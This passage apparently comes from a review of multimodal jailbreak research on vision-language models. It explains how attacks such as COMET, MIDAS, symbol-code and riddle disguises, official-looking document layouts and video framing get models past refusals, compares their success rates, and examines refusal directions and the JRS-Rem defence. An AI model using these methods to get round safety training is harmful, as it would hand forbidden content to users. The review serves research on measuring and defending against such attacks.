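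Sima and colleagues claimed that better visual reasoning makes a model more vulnerable. They compared open models with versions further trained in reasoning. Under the plain HADES attack, R1-Onevision complied with 65% of requests, compared with 30% for Qwen2.5-VL, the model it was built from. LLaVA-CoT complied with 25%, and its base model with 3%.

But MM-EUREKA-Qwen, another reasoning model built from Qwen2.5-VL, complied with 32%, almost the same as the base model. If reasoning weakened refusals, both reasoning models built from Qwen2.5-VL should show the effect. Further training can weaken refusals whatever its purpose, as the history of LLaVA suggests, and the three reasoning models were trained differently. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of more training without safety examples.

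GAMBIT starts from the opposite claim, that reasoning models had resisted earlier attacks better than non-reasoning models. Its tables cover four models of each kind, and the averages below are calculated from those tables. The tables lack VisCRA results for one model in each group.

| Attack | Models that answer directly | Reasoning models | Reasoning models without o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| HADES | 30% | 27% | 35% |
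| SI-Attack | 51% | 43% | 55% |
| VisCRA | 66% | 48% | 66% |
| GAMBIT | 89% | 76% | 91% |

All four attacks, including GAMBIT, succeeded less often on the reasoning models, but in every case the gap is due to o4-mini. Without it, the reasoning models were as vulnerable as the others or slightly more so. The table therefore shows that o4-mini was unusually hard to jailbreak, not that reasoning models in general are safer or less safe. Sima and colleagues mention that o4-mini has safety monitors that use reasoning, which could explain its low rates. When a model writes out its steps, attackers have more to steer, but developers also have more places to catch a forbidden request once the model has spelled it out.

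### How COMET builds a request

HIMRD, VisCRA and GAMBIT all start from an existing request and either remove part of it or scramble it. COMET, an attack that Yan and colleagues released in February 2026, rebuilds the request so that the target model needs several steps to understand it. Three helper models do this, and the target sees only the finished image and text.

The first stage works on text alone. A language model restates the request as a chain of factual descriptions, each needed to understand the next. In the lemonade example, the text would not name the drink. It might describe a sour fruit, something that balances its taste, and the custom of serving the result cold, then ask what people call it and how they prepare it. The facts are true and harmless, and the request follows from them.

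The helper model revises the chain in a loop. If K is the set of facts, Q(K) the restated request and R the forbidden answer, the aim is to find

K* = argmax over K of P(R | Q(K)) · (1 − P(refusal | Q(K))).

The second factor rewards a restatement that the target doesn't refuse. A restatement could avoid refusal by being too vague or by asking about something else, but it would then score badly on the first factor, which requires that the target still be likely to give the answer to the original request.

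The second stage links the text to a picture. The helper picks out the drawable objects in the chain, and an image generator puts them into an innocent scene with other objects that have nothing to do with the request. A third model then replaces the names of the drawn objects in the text with their places in the picture. The lemons might now be on a shelf among some toys, and the text would call them only "the objects on the left". To follow the chain, the target has to find the right objects, identify them and put them back into the argument.

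The last stage frames everything as an assessed task, with criteria for a good answer, that the model should complete as well as it can. Part of this framing is typed and part is in the picture. It has the same purpose as the contest in GAMBIT and the story in MML.

### COMET's results

Yan and colleagues used FigStep's questions and gave each attack five attempts. GPT-4.1 mini judged the answers with StrongREJECT, a scoring method that also rates how specific and convincing an answer is. On 350 questions from seven topics, COMET succeeded 100% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 98% on Qwen3-VL, 96% on GPT-4.1 and 94% on GPT-4.1 mini. A prompt shield made little difference. CS-DJ, which hides a request among unrelated photographs, averaged 40% on the same models.

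The comparison with more attacks used five other models and a smaller set of questions.

| Model | CS-DJ | HIMRD | FigStep | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5V | 56% | 72% | 64% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22% | 48% | 52% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 18% | 64% | 88% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10% | 90% | 62% | 96% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 14% | 4% | 60% | 84% |
| Mean | 24% | 56% | 65% | 94% |

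COMET beat every other attack on every model, with an especially large lead over HIMRD on Claude 4.5 Haiku. FigStep's success rate is surprisingly high for an attack from 2023. It succeeded 60% of the time on a Claude model from late 2025, while *OmniSafeBench-MM* measured 4% on Claude Sonnet 4. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Liu and colleagues found that FigStep succeeded on 4% of AdvBench requests, while Yan and colleagues report 52% on their own set.

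The question set probably explains much of the difference. It samples all ten of FigStep's topics, including the three on expert advice, so some of COMET's 94% may be answers to questions that few people would call dangerous. Allowing five attempts per question raises the figures further. All four attacks were tested under these conditions, so COMET's 29-point lead over FigStep is more informative than its 94%.

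The scoring also favours COMET because the assessed task tells the target what a good answer contains, and the judge then rates how specific and convincing the answer is. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that they steer the target with the kind of guidance meant for evaluating answers. This is a legitimate tactic for an attacker who wants detailed answers, but the other attacks did not give their targets the same help. A detailed answer can also be wrong, and nobody checked whether the answers would work.

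Another test supports the claim that COMET's pictures look harmless. Yan and colleagues asked DALL-E 3, a commercial image generator with its own safeguards, to draw the pictures for HIMRD and COMET in four styles. It produced between 4% and 8% of HIMRD's pictures and all of COMET's. An attacker using HIMRD can avoid these safeguards with an open generator, as Ma and colleagues did, but the safeguards still serve as an independent check of whether a picture looks harmless by itself.

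### How much of COMET is text

Yan and colleagues argue that COMET, their cross-modal entanglement attack, gets past safety training because it links picture and text. They tested each stage by itself on GPT-4.1 and reported the success rate and a harmfulness score from 0 to 1, averaged over successful answers only.

| What the attack contained | Success rate | Harmfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| Restated text only | 66% | 0.67 |
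| Links between picture and text only | 42% | 0.52 |
| Framing as an assessed task only | 24% | 0.86 |
| All three | 96% | 0.91 |

Restating the request in words, without an image, was the most effective single part of the attack and succeeded on two thirds of the questions. Linking and framing together added the other 30 percentage points. The links alone did worse than the restatement, and Yan and colleagues conclude that the links hide the meaning well only when combined with it.

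The table doesn't show how the remaining 30 points divide, because it has no version with the restated text and the framing but without the links. Such a version could reach 70%, leaving room for the picture to play a substantial role, or 95%, in which case the picture would contribute almost nothing on this model and COMET would be essentially a text jailbreak. *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (2026) comes closer to settling such questions, because it pairs its visual riddles and other attacks with text-only versions.

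The framing has a different effect from the other two parts. It rarely got an answer by itself, but the answers it did get were nearly as full as those from the complete attack. MML's story had also made answers fuller. This helps explain why, in Yan and colleagues' attention maps, the model attends to the task description when the assessment criteria are present.

Developers have to stop COMET whether it succeeds mainly because of its images or its text, but the cause affects the remedy. If GPT-4.1 fails to recognise a forbidden request described in neutral, factual language, training on more pictures will not fix most of the weakness. Developers would also need text examples that teach the model to refuse a request when it infers a forbidden meaning.

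### More steps, weaker answers

Yan and colleagues also varied the number of inferences, or hops, in the chain. As they added hops, the attack's success rate rose towards 100%, while the harmfulness score of the successful answers gradually fell. The text also became easier for a language model to predict, which they take as a sign that it read more naturally. HIMRD's text was very hard to predict, which might attract attention.

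They attribute the weaker answers to the model using more of its effort to recover the request. There are at least two other possible explanations. A long chain of descriptions can lose precision, so that the model answers a slightly different question, as when a roundabout description of lemonade also fits other cold drinks. The average can also fall without any single answer getting worse. A short chain succeeds only on the easier questions. If a longer chain also succeeds on harder ones, but with vaguer answers, those answers lower the average. Comparing the same questions at every length would tell these explanations apart.

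Whatever the cause, the result means that attackers who want useful answers can gain only so much by adding complexity. Beyond some point, each extra inference the model must make reduces refusals but also makes the content less useful. A model that reasons better would presumably lose less of that usefulness.

*MIDAS* lengthens the task in a different way, by breaking the key words of a request into fragments and hiding them in several pictures, each a small puzzle. The target model solves the puzzles in order, puts the fragments into the gaps in the typed text and answers in an assigned role. The attack succeeded 81% of the time, averaged over three sets of requests and four commercial models, including GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

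On 50 AdvBench requests with GPT-4o, the full attack succeeded 80% of the time. The success rate fell to 70% when each key word stayed whole, to 50% with a single picture, and to 22% without the puzzles. At least on this model, working through the puzzles apparently mattered far more than splitting the words, even though the attack is named for dispersing meaning over many images.

Liu and colleagues attribute this to timing. In their comparison on HADES requests, the first clearly forbidden words appeared 65% of the way through an answer under MIDAS and 48% under VisCRA. The reasoning was also more than seven times as long under MIDAS. They argue that a model already well into a task is less likely to stop. This agrees with Sima and colleagues' observation that early descriptions of harm lead to refusals. But the two attacks differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that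 the delay causes the compliance.

### What each check can see

In the third family, cross-modal reasoning attacks, the model needs knowledge of the world to recover the request, such as the fact that people make lemonade from lemons, sugar and water. The number of steps alone doesn't put an attack in this family. MIDAS takes more steps than HIMRD, but a program written for its puzzles could solve them all and recover the forbidden words, so MIDAS is closer to an encoded-input attack repeated several times than to COMET.

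The lemonade rule shows what this means for a defender who checks the text and the picture separately.

| Family | What a text check sees | What an image check sees | Inferences needed to recover the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural: a photographed note asks for the recipe | A neutral instruction to follow the note | The whole request in readable words | None, because reading is enough |
| Encoded-input: the letters on the note are shifted | Instructions for shifting letters back | A meaningless string | None beyond one mechanical decoding step |
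| Cross-modal reasoning: a photograph shows the ingredients | A question about making a summer drink from the things shown | Lemons, sugar and a jug of water | At least two: what the objects are, and which drink they make |

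## 2026: controlled tests of what the picture adds

Without a picture, COMET's restated text succeeded on two thirds of the questions, but Yan and colleagues did not test how much the picture added to the complete attack. Several studies from 2026 come closer to measuring this by keeping the forbidden request fixed and changing one part of the attack, such as whether a clue is drawn or written. In these studies, pictures made some models easier to jailbreak, but had no effect on others or even made them harder to jailbreak. The typed part of an attack often mattered more than the picture.

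### Four disguises and their text versions

Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues built four disguises for *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, a paper at the ICML machine learning conference. They tested them on six models, using requests from HarmBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests. Under the lemonade rule, the disguises would look like this:

- **Symbol code:** One picture is a key that pairs coloured shapes with words, and another spells out the lemonade request in those shapes.
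- **Replaced object:** A photograph shows a lemonade stall with a banana where the lemonade should be.
- **Replaced text:** A recipe book's cover has a harmless word where its title should have "lemonade".
- **Analogy riddle:** Three rows of drawings pair grapes with wine, apples with cider, and lemons with a question mark.

The symbol code is an encoded-input attack, because looking up each shape in the key recovers the request. The other three are cross-modal reasoning attacks. Their typed text contains the request with up to four revealing words replaced by placeholders, and the model has to infer those words from the pictures. In all four attacks, the typed text also includes an instruction to decode the pictures first. Without that instruction, models often just described the pictures.

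Three text-only controls cover the four disguises. The control for the symbol code replaces each word with an invented one and gives the key as text, so it is a very close match. The control for the riddles is the written versions from which an image generator drew the pictures. The two replacement disguises share a control, which uses sentences where a harmless word stands in for the forbidden one. This is the loosest match, because a sentence and a photograph give different clues.

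Three language models graded each answer as a refusal, a misunderstanding, partial compliance or full compliance. Only full compliance counted as a success, and when the judges had no majority, the lowest grade counted. All three agreed on 84% of 3,975 answers, and they split between refusal and full compliance on only 24. Two of the judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, were also among the targets.

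### Pictures against words

The table gives success rates over five tries, except for the riddles, which have a different rule.

| Disguise | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3-VL-32B | Qwen3-VL-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code in words | 10.7% | 89.3% | 15.1% | 5.7% | 84.9% | 86.8% |
| Code in pictures | 40.9% | 97.5% | 14.5% | 8.2% | 87.4% | 86.2% |
| Replaced word in sentences | 8.1% | 58.8% | 19.0% | 16.9% | 39.0% | 29.5% |
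| Replaced object in pictures | 4.1% | 52.0% | 45.6% | 11.5% | 41.1% | 35.6% |
| Replaced text in pictures | 12.9% | 32.8% | 48.6% | 14.4% | 58.1% | 51.5% |
| Riddle in words | 39.6% | 67.9% | – | 24.5% | 62.3% | 51.6% |
| Riddle in pictures | 13.8% | 52.2% | 6.3% | 13.2% | 38.4% | 29.6% |

The table allows 23 comparisons between a picture and its text version, and the picture did better in 11 of them.

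Azulay and colleagues report in their abstract that drawing the symbol code instead of typing it raised the success rate on Claude Haiku 4.5 by 30 percentage points. That is by far the largest gap for this disguise. The increase was 8 points on Gemini 3 Flash, and on the other four models the two versions came within 3 points of each other. Even on Claude, the effect depended on the subject. Of the 33 requests about cybercrime, 2 succeeded when the code was typed and 24 when it was drawn, which accounts for nearly half of the total increase. For misinformation, the success rate was 33% with either version.

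GPT-5.2 resisted the code in both forms. Judging by the percentages, 13 of 159 requests succeeded with pictures, and 11 of those asked for misinformation. None of the requests about illegal activities, harassment, or chemical and biological weapons succeeded.

Gemini 3.1 Pro has a different weakness. It resisted the code as well in pictures as in words, but attacks that replaced objects or text in images succeeded more than twice as often as those that replaced words in sentences. Perhaps its safety training covers codes better than scenes. The looser control could also explain some of this difference, if the photographs gave better clues than the sentences did.

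Azulay and colleagues see these results as evidence of the cross-modal alignment gap, and Claude's result supports that. The broader claim that pictures are generally more dangerous than text would need much more evidence, and the riddle results count against it. Written riddles succeeded more often than drawn ones, by 11 to 26 points, on all five models and with both scores.

The riddles also help test whether models refuse less reliably when they have to infer a request. Written riddles succeeded 40% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 25% on GPT-5.2, compared with 11% and 6% for the written code. Both models may have been better at refusing a request they had decoded than one they had inferred, but the riddle attack also had more chances to succeed. It counted as a success if any combination of candidate riddles worked, and three candidates for each of four hidden words make 81 combinations.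 The written code had only five tries, yet it did better than the written riddles on the other three models.

### Refusals and misunderstandings

An attack can fail without a refusal if the model doesn't work out what the picture means. When Azulay and colleagues replaced an object in the pictures they sent to Qwen3-VL-235B, the model refused in only 1.6% of its responses and misunderstood in 64%. They warn that many attacks may have failed because of limited visual reasoning, so the same attacks could work better on models that reason better about images.

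Their breakdown of the responses also helps explain why results differed between pictures and words. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused the typed code 95% of the time and almost never misunderstood it. It refused the drawn code 46% of the time and misunderstood it 37% of the time. Among the responses where it didn't misunderstand, it complied about 4% of the time with the typed code and 21% with the drawn code. Poor reading therefore seems to have hidden some of Claude's vulnerability to the drawn code.

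For the riddles, the same calculation gives different results for different models. Qwen3-VL-235B misunderstood drawn riddles 70% of the time and written ones 38% of the time. Among the remaining responses, it complied about equally often, 56% of the time for drawn riddles and 55% for written ones, so misunderstanding is enough to explain why drawn riddles did worse on this model. Among Claude's remaining responses, it complied 17% of the time for drawn riddles and 35% for written ones, so written riddles still worked better. The calculation is rough, because a model can refuse a suspicious puzzle without having solved it, and the riddles it misunderstands may hide different kinds of requests from those it solves.

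Better vision won't necessarily make these attacks more successful, because a model also has to understand a request to recognise it as forbidden. The symbol code succeeded on 97.5% of requests with Gemini 3 Flash but only 14.5% with the more capable Gemini 3.1 Pro. If Google improved both the model's vision and its refusals, the better refusals outweighed any advantage the better vision gave the attack.

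### Changing one part at a time

*MMJailBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) varied the parts of an attack separately. It combined 272 forbidden requests with six ways of framing them, such as a story or an academic analysis. Each combination was tested with five kinds of relevant picture, and with the instruction either typed or written in an image. All 16,320 test cases were run on each of 16 models. GPT-5 scored the answers from 1 to 5 for harm, and a score of at least 4 counted as a successful attack.

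To find out whether any picture would do, they also tried irrelevant pictures and none at all.

| Picture | Success rate | Change from no picture |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.8% | – |
| Nature scene | 35.5% | +0.7 points |
| Random noise | 35.5% | +0.8 points |
| Blank | 37.0% | +2.2 points |
| Something dangerous | 43.2% | +8.5 points |
| Person in a professional role | 43.6% | +8.8 points |
| Scene related to the task | 44.9% | +10.1 points |
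| Identity credential | 45.2% | +10.5 points |
| Authorisation document | 47.7% | +13.0 points |

Irrelevant pictures made very little difference, so the effect comes mainly from what a picture shows. In the HADES experiment on LLaVA-1.5, by contrast, a blank picture accounted for about two thirds of the increase. Newer models may be less sensitive to the presence of an image. But an average can hide opposite shifts in different models, and *The Uncontrolled Variable* found large shifts in only some models.

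A picture of something dangerous raised the success rate by 8.5 points, though one might expect it to make a model more careful. An authorisation document added another 4.5 points. Wang and colleagues emphasise these documents, which they think make a request look legitimate. They may be right, but authority explains only a small part of the result.

On average, attacks succeeded 51% of the time when the instruction was typed and 41% when it was written in an image. Excluding the images that the models misread raised the second figure only to 42%. In 2023, by contrast, FigStep had worked better on LLaVA as an image than as typed text. Developers have probably trained many newer models to refuse written requests in images, though the benchmark can't confirm this. The effect of moving the instruction from text to an image again varied widely between models, changing the success rate by less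 than 1 point on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 34 points on Gemini 3 Flash and more than 50 on LLaVA-OneVision-1.5.

Framing had the largest effect of the three. The gap between the best and worst framing was 9 points on GPT-5 and as much as 91 on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, while the gap between the best and worst relevant picture never exceeded about 11 points. This fits the tests of MML, in which a fictional frame raised the success rate more than the disguise did. The comparison favours framing, though, because Wang and colleagues took their framings from known jailbreak strategies, whereas their pictures only add context to a request that is already explicit. A picture that hides part of the request might have a larger effect. The benchmark also has no plainly worded versions of the requests, so it doesn't measure the effect of a relevant picture when the user simply asks.

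### Requests that look like official documents

In *Dressed in Authority*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) built an attack around images of official-looking documents. They collected photographs from the web and had a language model write forbidden requests about them, producing 2,500 photograph-request pairs. They then reworded each request as a neutral headline and placed it, with its photograph, on a page that looked like a scientific journal, a newspaper or an official form. In the typed text, they asked the target model to infer what the document contained.

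This attack succeeded 65% to 69% of the time on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Qwen-VL-Max and Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 16% to 32% for the MM-SafetyBench attack. Liu and colleagues also tested three other models on a sample of 500 requests. The attack succeeded 61% of the time on GPT-5.1, 64% on Gemini 3 and 60% on Grok 4.1, compared with 5%, 8% and 19% for the original photographs and requests.

Liu and colleagues suggest that models learn to trust official layouts because their pretraining data contains so many journals, newspapers and forms. They compare this to the Milgram experiments, in which people obeyed an authority figure who told them to give what they believed were painful electric shocks.

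On GPT-4o, the original pairs succeeded on 9% of requests, averaged over the five subjects. Rewording alone raised this to 35%, and the complete attack reached 66%. The 31-point gain from the last step cannot be attributed to the official layout alone, because that step also moves the request from typed text into the picture and adds a new typed instruction.

Two other experiments test the effect of the layout more directly. Removing the logos lowered the success rate from 74% to 54% for pages that imitated a particular journal, and from 42% to 27% for pages that imitated a newspaper. When Liu and colleagues then removed every official feature, leaving the words and photograph on a blank background, the success rate again fell substantially. Since the request and the photograph stayed the same, this is good evidence that the layout itself makes models more likely to comply.

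However, the layout's success depends on the typed instruction. The attack succeeded 10% of the time when the text only asked for a description of the image, and 56% to 58% of the time with each of three differently worded instructions to infer the document's answer. Liu and colleagues did not try typing the headline along with a statement that it came from a journal, so their results don't show whether the appearance of authority has to come from the image.

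Their result for GPT-5.1 is hard to reconcile with *MMJailBench*, where the attacks succeeded only 2% of the time on GPT-5 and changing the kind of relevant picture shifted the rate by less than 1 point. The two models may differ, but the requests also differ. *MMJailBench* keeps the forbidden intent explicit, while Liu and colleagues soften the wording, which may produce milder answers that a lenient judge could count as successes. When Liu and colleagues compared their judge with human experts on 100 cases, the humans counted 69 successes and the judge counted 65. That makes leniency a less likely explanation, although similar totals don't guarantee that the judges agreed on each case.

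### From one picture to a video

Many VLMs also accept video, which they process as a series of frames. In *Breaking Multimodal LLM Safety via Video-Driven Prompting*, a paper for the 2026 CVPR computer vision conference, Wang, He and colleagues tested whether a request is more likely to succeed in a video than in a still image. They repeated each attack picture four times to make a video with identical frames. This changes the format but not the content, so the comparison is well controlled.

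The tests used 2,000 requests on three open models and 160 on GPT-4.1 nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash. FigStep did slightly better as a video on all five models, and its average success rate rose from 25.9% to 28.6%. The largest gain was on GPT-4.1 nano, from 22.5% to 28.1%, or nine requests.

Wang and colleagues' table only partly supports their claim that videos made this way tend to be more effective than single images. The MM-SafetyBench attack with an illustration and lettering fell from 24.0% to 22.7%, and the altered-pixel picture of Qi and colleagues fell from 6.7% to 5.6%. Results for the other three kinds of picture changed by less than 1 point on average. FigStep's gain may be real, but it doesn't show a general weakness in how models handle video.

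The paper's own attack averages 36.4%, about 8 points more than the FigStep video. It words the request differently in each frame, selects frames whose visual features resemble those of harmless requests, and uses its own typed instruction. Any of these differences might explain the lead. Sending the four frames as separate images would show whether the video format contributes anything.

### One attack, many success rates

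Many later studies include FigStep as a baseline, so it is a useful check on whether published rates are comparable. The rates below differ widely, sometimes for the same model.

| Study | Model | Requests | Judge | FigStep's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Sample of FigStep's own questions | GPT-4.1 mini with StrongREJECT | 60% in five tries |
| Azulay and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5 | HarmBench | Majority of three models | 33.0% in one try, 45.9% in five |
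| Azulay and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | HarmBench | Majority of three models | 3.0% in one try, 3.8% in five |
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | Small version of MM-SafetyBench | GPT-4o | 46%, averaged over 13 subjects |
| Wang and colleagues, on video | Qwen2-VL | JailBreakV-28K | Llama Guard 3 | 31.8% |
| Wang and colleagues, on video | Qwen2-VL | JailBreakV-28K | GPT-4o mini | 42.9% |

On Claude Haiku 4.5, FigStep, an attack from 2023, had a higher success rate than all four of Azulay and colleagues' own disguises, the best of which reached 40.9%. It was less successful on most of the other models, with rates between 4% and 11% on four of them. An old attack can evidently still work on one developer's model after it has largely stopped working on another's.

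Both studies allowed five tries, so the number of tries can't explain the gap between 60% and 45.9%. The choice of questions could, because Yan and colleagues' sample includes FigStep's three expert-advice topics. If questions on those topics made up three tenths of the sample and every attack on them succeeded, the success rate on the rest would have been 43%, close to the HarmBench figure. Chance may also contribute. Yan and colleagues report only multiples of 2% for this sample, which suggests about 50 questions, and a 60% rate on 50 questions has a margin of error of roughly 14 points.

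The result on GPT-4.1 shows how much easy questions can inflate a success rate. In five of the 13 subjects, including legal, financial and health advice, GPT-4.1 answered every plain typed request. This raised the average for plain requests to 45% over all 13 subjects, and FigStep's average was barely higher at 46%. On the other eight subjects, FigStep averaged 14% and plain requests 10%. The official-looking documents averaged 84% over all the subjects and 76% over those eight, so their advantage remains without the easy subjects. All these averages are imprecise because some subjects have very few requests.

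Changing only the judge can matter just as much. In the video study, FigStep's success rate on Qwen2-VL was 11 percentage points higher with GPT-4o mini as the judge than with Llama Guard 3. The judge also affects how much better a new attack appears. With Llama Guard 3, the attack with a different wording in each frame led the FigStep video by 10 points on Qwen2-VL and 8 on Qwen2.5-VL. With GPT-4o mini, the leads were 4 and 2 points.

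Model versions also make comparison difficult. None of these studies tests a model released since September 2026, so their success rates may not hold for the newest systems.

### What five tries add

The symbol code on Claude Haiku 4.5 shows how far the best-of-*k* formula can overstate the gain from repeated tries. The attack succeeded on 15.1% of requests in a single try. For five tries, the formula gives

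1 − (1 − 0.151)^5 ≈ 56%.

The measured rate after five tries was 40.9%, although each new try used a different set of symbols. Part of the shortfall arises because the single try succeeded slightly more often than average. Claude complied in 13.5% of all tries, which would give 52% after five independent tries, still 11 points above the measured rate.

Requests of unequal difficulty can explain the rest. Suppose that Claude never answers 46% of the requests and has a one-in-four chance of answering each of the others on every try. The average success rate per try is then 0.54 × 0.25, or 13.5%, as measured. After five tries, it is

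0.54 × (1 − 0.75^5) ≈ 41%,

which almost exactly matches the result. Real requests won't divide so neatly into two groups, but the differences between subjects point the same way. After five tries, the drawn code had succeeded on 73% of requests about cybercrime and only 25% of those about harassment.

Retrying helps an attacker most when results vary between tries. With five tries, FigStep's success rate rose from 33.0% to 45.9% on Claude but stayed at 10.1% on Gemini 3 Flash.

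## What happens inside the model when it fails to refuse

A success rate doesn't show why an attack works. A model that answers a forbidden request in a picture may have failed to recognise the request as forbidden, or it may have recognised this and answered anyway. To fix the first problem, developers probably need to add more such pictures to the model's safety training, while to fix the second they need to make the link between recognising and refusing more reliable. Researchers have tried to tell these cases apart by examining the internal vectors of open models.

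### The refusal direction

Each layer of a language model computes a new vector, called a hidden state, for every input token. Researchers pay most attention to the hidden state of the last input token, because the model uses it to choose the first word of its answer. If the model is about to refuse, that hidden state should contain some sign of it.

In text models that sign is surprisingly simple. As Azulay and colleagues summarise it, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues showed in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) that refusal depends on a feature with almost only one dimension. To find it, researchers average the hidden states for harmful prompts, do the same for harmless prompts, and subtract. If μ stands for an average, the refusal direction is

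r = (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) / ‖μ_harmful − μ_harmless‖,

and the strength of the refusal signal in a hidden state h is its projection onto that direction, h · r. Under the lemonade rule, a typed request for the recipe should give a high value and a question about the weather a low one.

The same kind of direction affects VLMs. In *When Safety Overrides Vision* (2026), suppressing this direction made Qwen3-VL, LLaVA-v1.6 and Phi-3-Vision decline far fewer questions about the same pictures, and amplifying it made them decline more. These were ordinary questions, so the experiment doesn't show that jailbreaks work by weakening the direction.

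The difference between the two averages may also mix recognising harm with deciding to refuse, because a model usually does both when a harmful prompt is typed.

### Three explanations and what they predict

Suppose an assistant is supposed to refuse requests for a lemonade recipe, but gives the recipe when the request appears in a photographed note. The simplest explanation is that it didn't recognize the request as forbidden. If so, its hidden states should be similar for images of forbidden and harmless requests. FigStep's 2023 plots supported this explanation, because the two kinds of request overlapped once they were in images.

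Alternatively, the model may register that a request is harmful but still not refuse it. In that case, a classifier should be able to detect the harm in the hidden states, while the refusal signal stays low.

Another possibility is that the picture pushes the assistant into a separate jailbreak state. If so, the hidden states for forbidden requests that it answers should form a group distinct from those for refused requests and harmless ones, and moving a hidden state into or out of that group should change the response.

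The last two explanations are hard to tell apart. If harm and refusal are two separate quantities, answered forbidden requests will be high on harm and low on refusal. Because no other kind of request has this combination, they will form their own group even if there is nothing special about the model's state.

Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, found evidence that the model fails to recognize unsafe inputs. They trained simple linear classifiers to tell safe inputs from unsafe ones using the model's hidden states. The classifiers worked on typed inputs but did poorly on inputs that combined text and pictures, even when trained on such combinations. Zou and colleagues conclude that a picture makes the model overestimate the safety of what it receives.

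### Measuring the push towards an answer

Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind *Jailbroken*, dispute this in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*. They object that the evidence for failed recognition comes from requests whose harmful words had been moved from the text into the picture, which changes the wording as well as adding a picture. Some subjects, such as fraud, are also hard to draw, so the picture may not make clear what the user wants.

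They therefore kept the forbidden request in plain text and added a picture, as if a user typed a request for the lemonade recipe and attached a drawing of a lemonade stall. They ran three open models (LLaVA-1.5-7B, ShareGPT4V-7B and InternVL-Chat-19B) on 7,290 such inputs from HADES and MM-SafetyBench and 3,000 harmless ones from LLaVA's training data.

The hidden states fell into three groups: harmless requests, refused requests and forbidden requests that the model answered. In the middle and later layers, linear classifiers separated the groups almost perfectly. Along the main axis of variation, the answered forbidden requests lay near the refused ones and away from the harmless ones. Many of the answers to forbidden requests also contained warnings. Wei and colleagues conclude that the models detect harm but enter a distinct state in which they don't refuse.

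The gap between harmful and harmless inputs is weaker evidence than it looks. The harmless inputs came from a different dataset, with different kinds of pictures and questions, so a classifier could separate the groups by their source. The harmful words were also typed, so the models may have recognised them from the text alone. The gap is therefore little evidence that the models recognise harm that appears only in a picture.

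The count of warnings is also weak, because it relies on a list that includes general phrases such as "it is important to note". Another phrase on the list, "it is essential to", appears in a sentence of harmful advice in the paper's sample answer.

The split between refused and answered requests is more convincing, since both groups come from the same data. Wei and colleagues use it to define a jailbreak direction at each layer:

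d = (μ_answered − μ_refused) / ‖μ_answered − μ_refused‖.

They then run each request with and without its picture. If h(I, T) is the hidden state for picture and text together and h(T) the one for the text alone, the jailbreak-related shift is

s = [h(I, T) − h(T)] · d.

The quantity s measures how far the picture pushes the model from refusing towards answering. Dividing s by the length of the whole change the picture causes gives a number between −1 and 1. This number tended to be above 0.3 for forbidden requests that the model answered and below 0.1 for harmless requests.

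Two experiments on LLaVA-1.5-7B link the shift to what a picture shows. In one, Wei and colleagues covered illustrations with varying amounts of noise. The shift and the attack's success rate were both higher when more of the harmful scene remained visible. The other experiment used the five illustrations that HADES provides for each request. Illustrations that matched the request more closely produced larger shifts and more forbidden answers, even though the typed words were identical.

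### A defence that removes the shift

If the shift causes the forbidden answers, removing it should restore the refusals. Wei and colleagues' defence, JRS-Rem, checks the normalised shift before the model writes its first word. At any layer where the value exceeds 0.2, it subtracts s · d from the last token's hidden state and leaves the rest of the picture's effect in place. The defence needs no training, only two extra passes over the input and a direction calculated from 50 answered and 50 refused requests.

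The table gives success rates without and with the defence for typed requests accompanied by an illustration and lettering. RedTeam2K is another collection of harmful requests.

| Model | HADES | MM-SafetyBench | RedTeam2K |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 84.9% → 12.4% | 81.4% → 11.7% | 49.8% → 21.9% |
| ShareGPT4V-7B | 71.7% → 2.1% | 73.1% → 5.1% | 39.2% → 9.1% |
| InternVL-Chat-19B | 31.7% → 6.1% | 73.1% → 5.7% | 43.6% → 9.6% |
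| Qwen2-VL-7B | 14.9% → 2.8% | 20.6% → 3.7% | 20.5% → 1.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 11.1% → 2.0% | 17.4% → 4.3% | 13.8% → 2.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.4% → 0.9% | 6.0% → 2.9% | 7.0% → 3.1% |

The defence helped every model, but Qwen3-VL-8B had little room to improve because it already refused nearly all of these requests, in which the user openly states what they want.

Performance on ordinary tasks dropped only slightly. LLaVA-1.5-7B's score on MM-Vet, a test of general visual skills, fell from 32.1 to 31.6, and its scores on two other tests didn't change. None of the six models lost more than 1.5 points on MM-Vet or on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions. But these tests weren't designed to measure over-refusal, which is most likely on harmless requests that look alarming, such as a question about a photograph of a kitchen knife.

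The defence's results varied more between models when the harmful words appeared only in the picture. On the HADES requests, it cut the attack success rate from 68% to 4% on InternVL and from 67% to 9% on ShareGPT4V, but only from 67% to 35% on LLaVA. Failed recognition could explain some of the attacks that still worked on LLaVA.

Wei and colleagues also report success against MML, but their version of the attack kept the original typed request and disguised only the picture. The model could read the request without decoding anything, so this result is weak evidence of success against the real attack. Their tests on pictures with altered pixels and on SI-Attack are more useful. On LLaVA, the attack success rate fell from 76% to 11% for the altered pictures and from 85% to 15% for SI-Attack.

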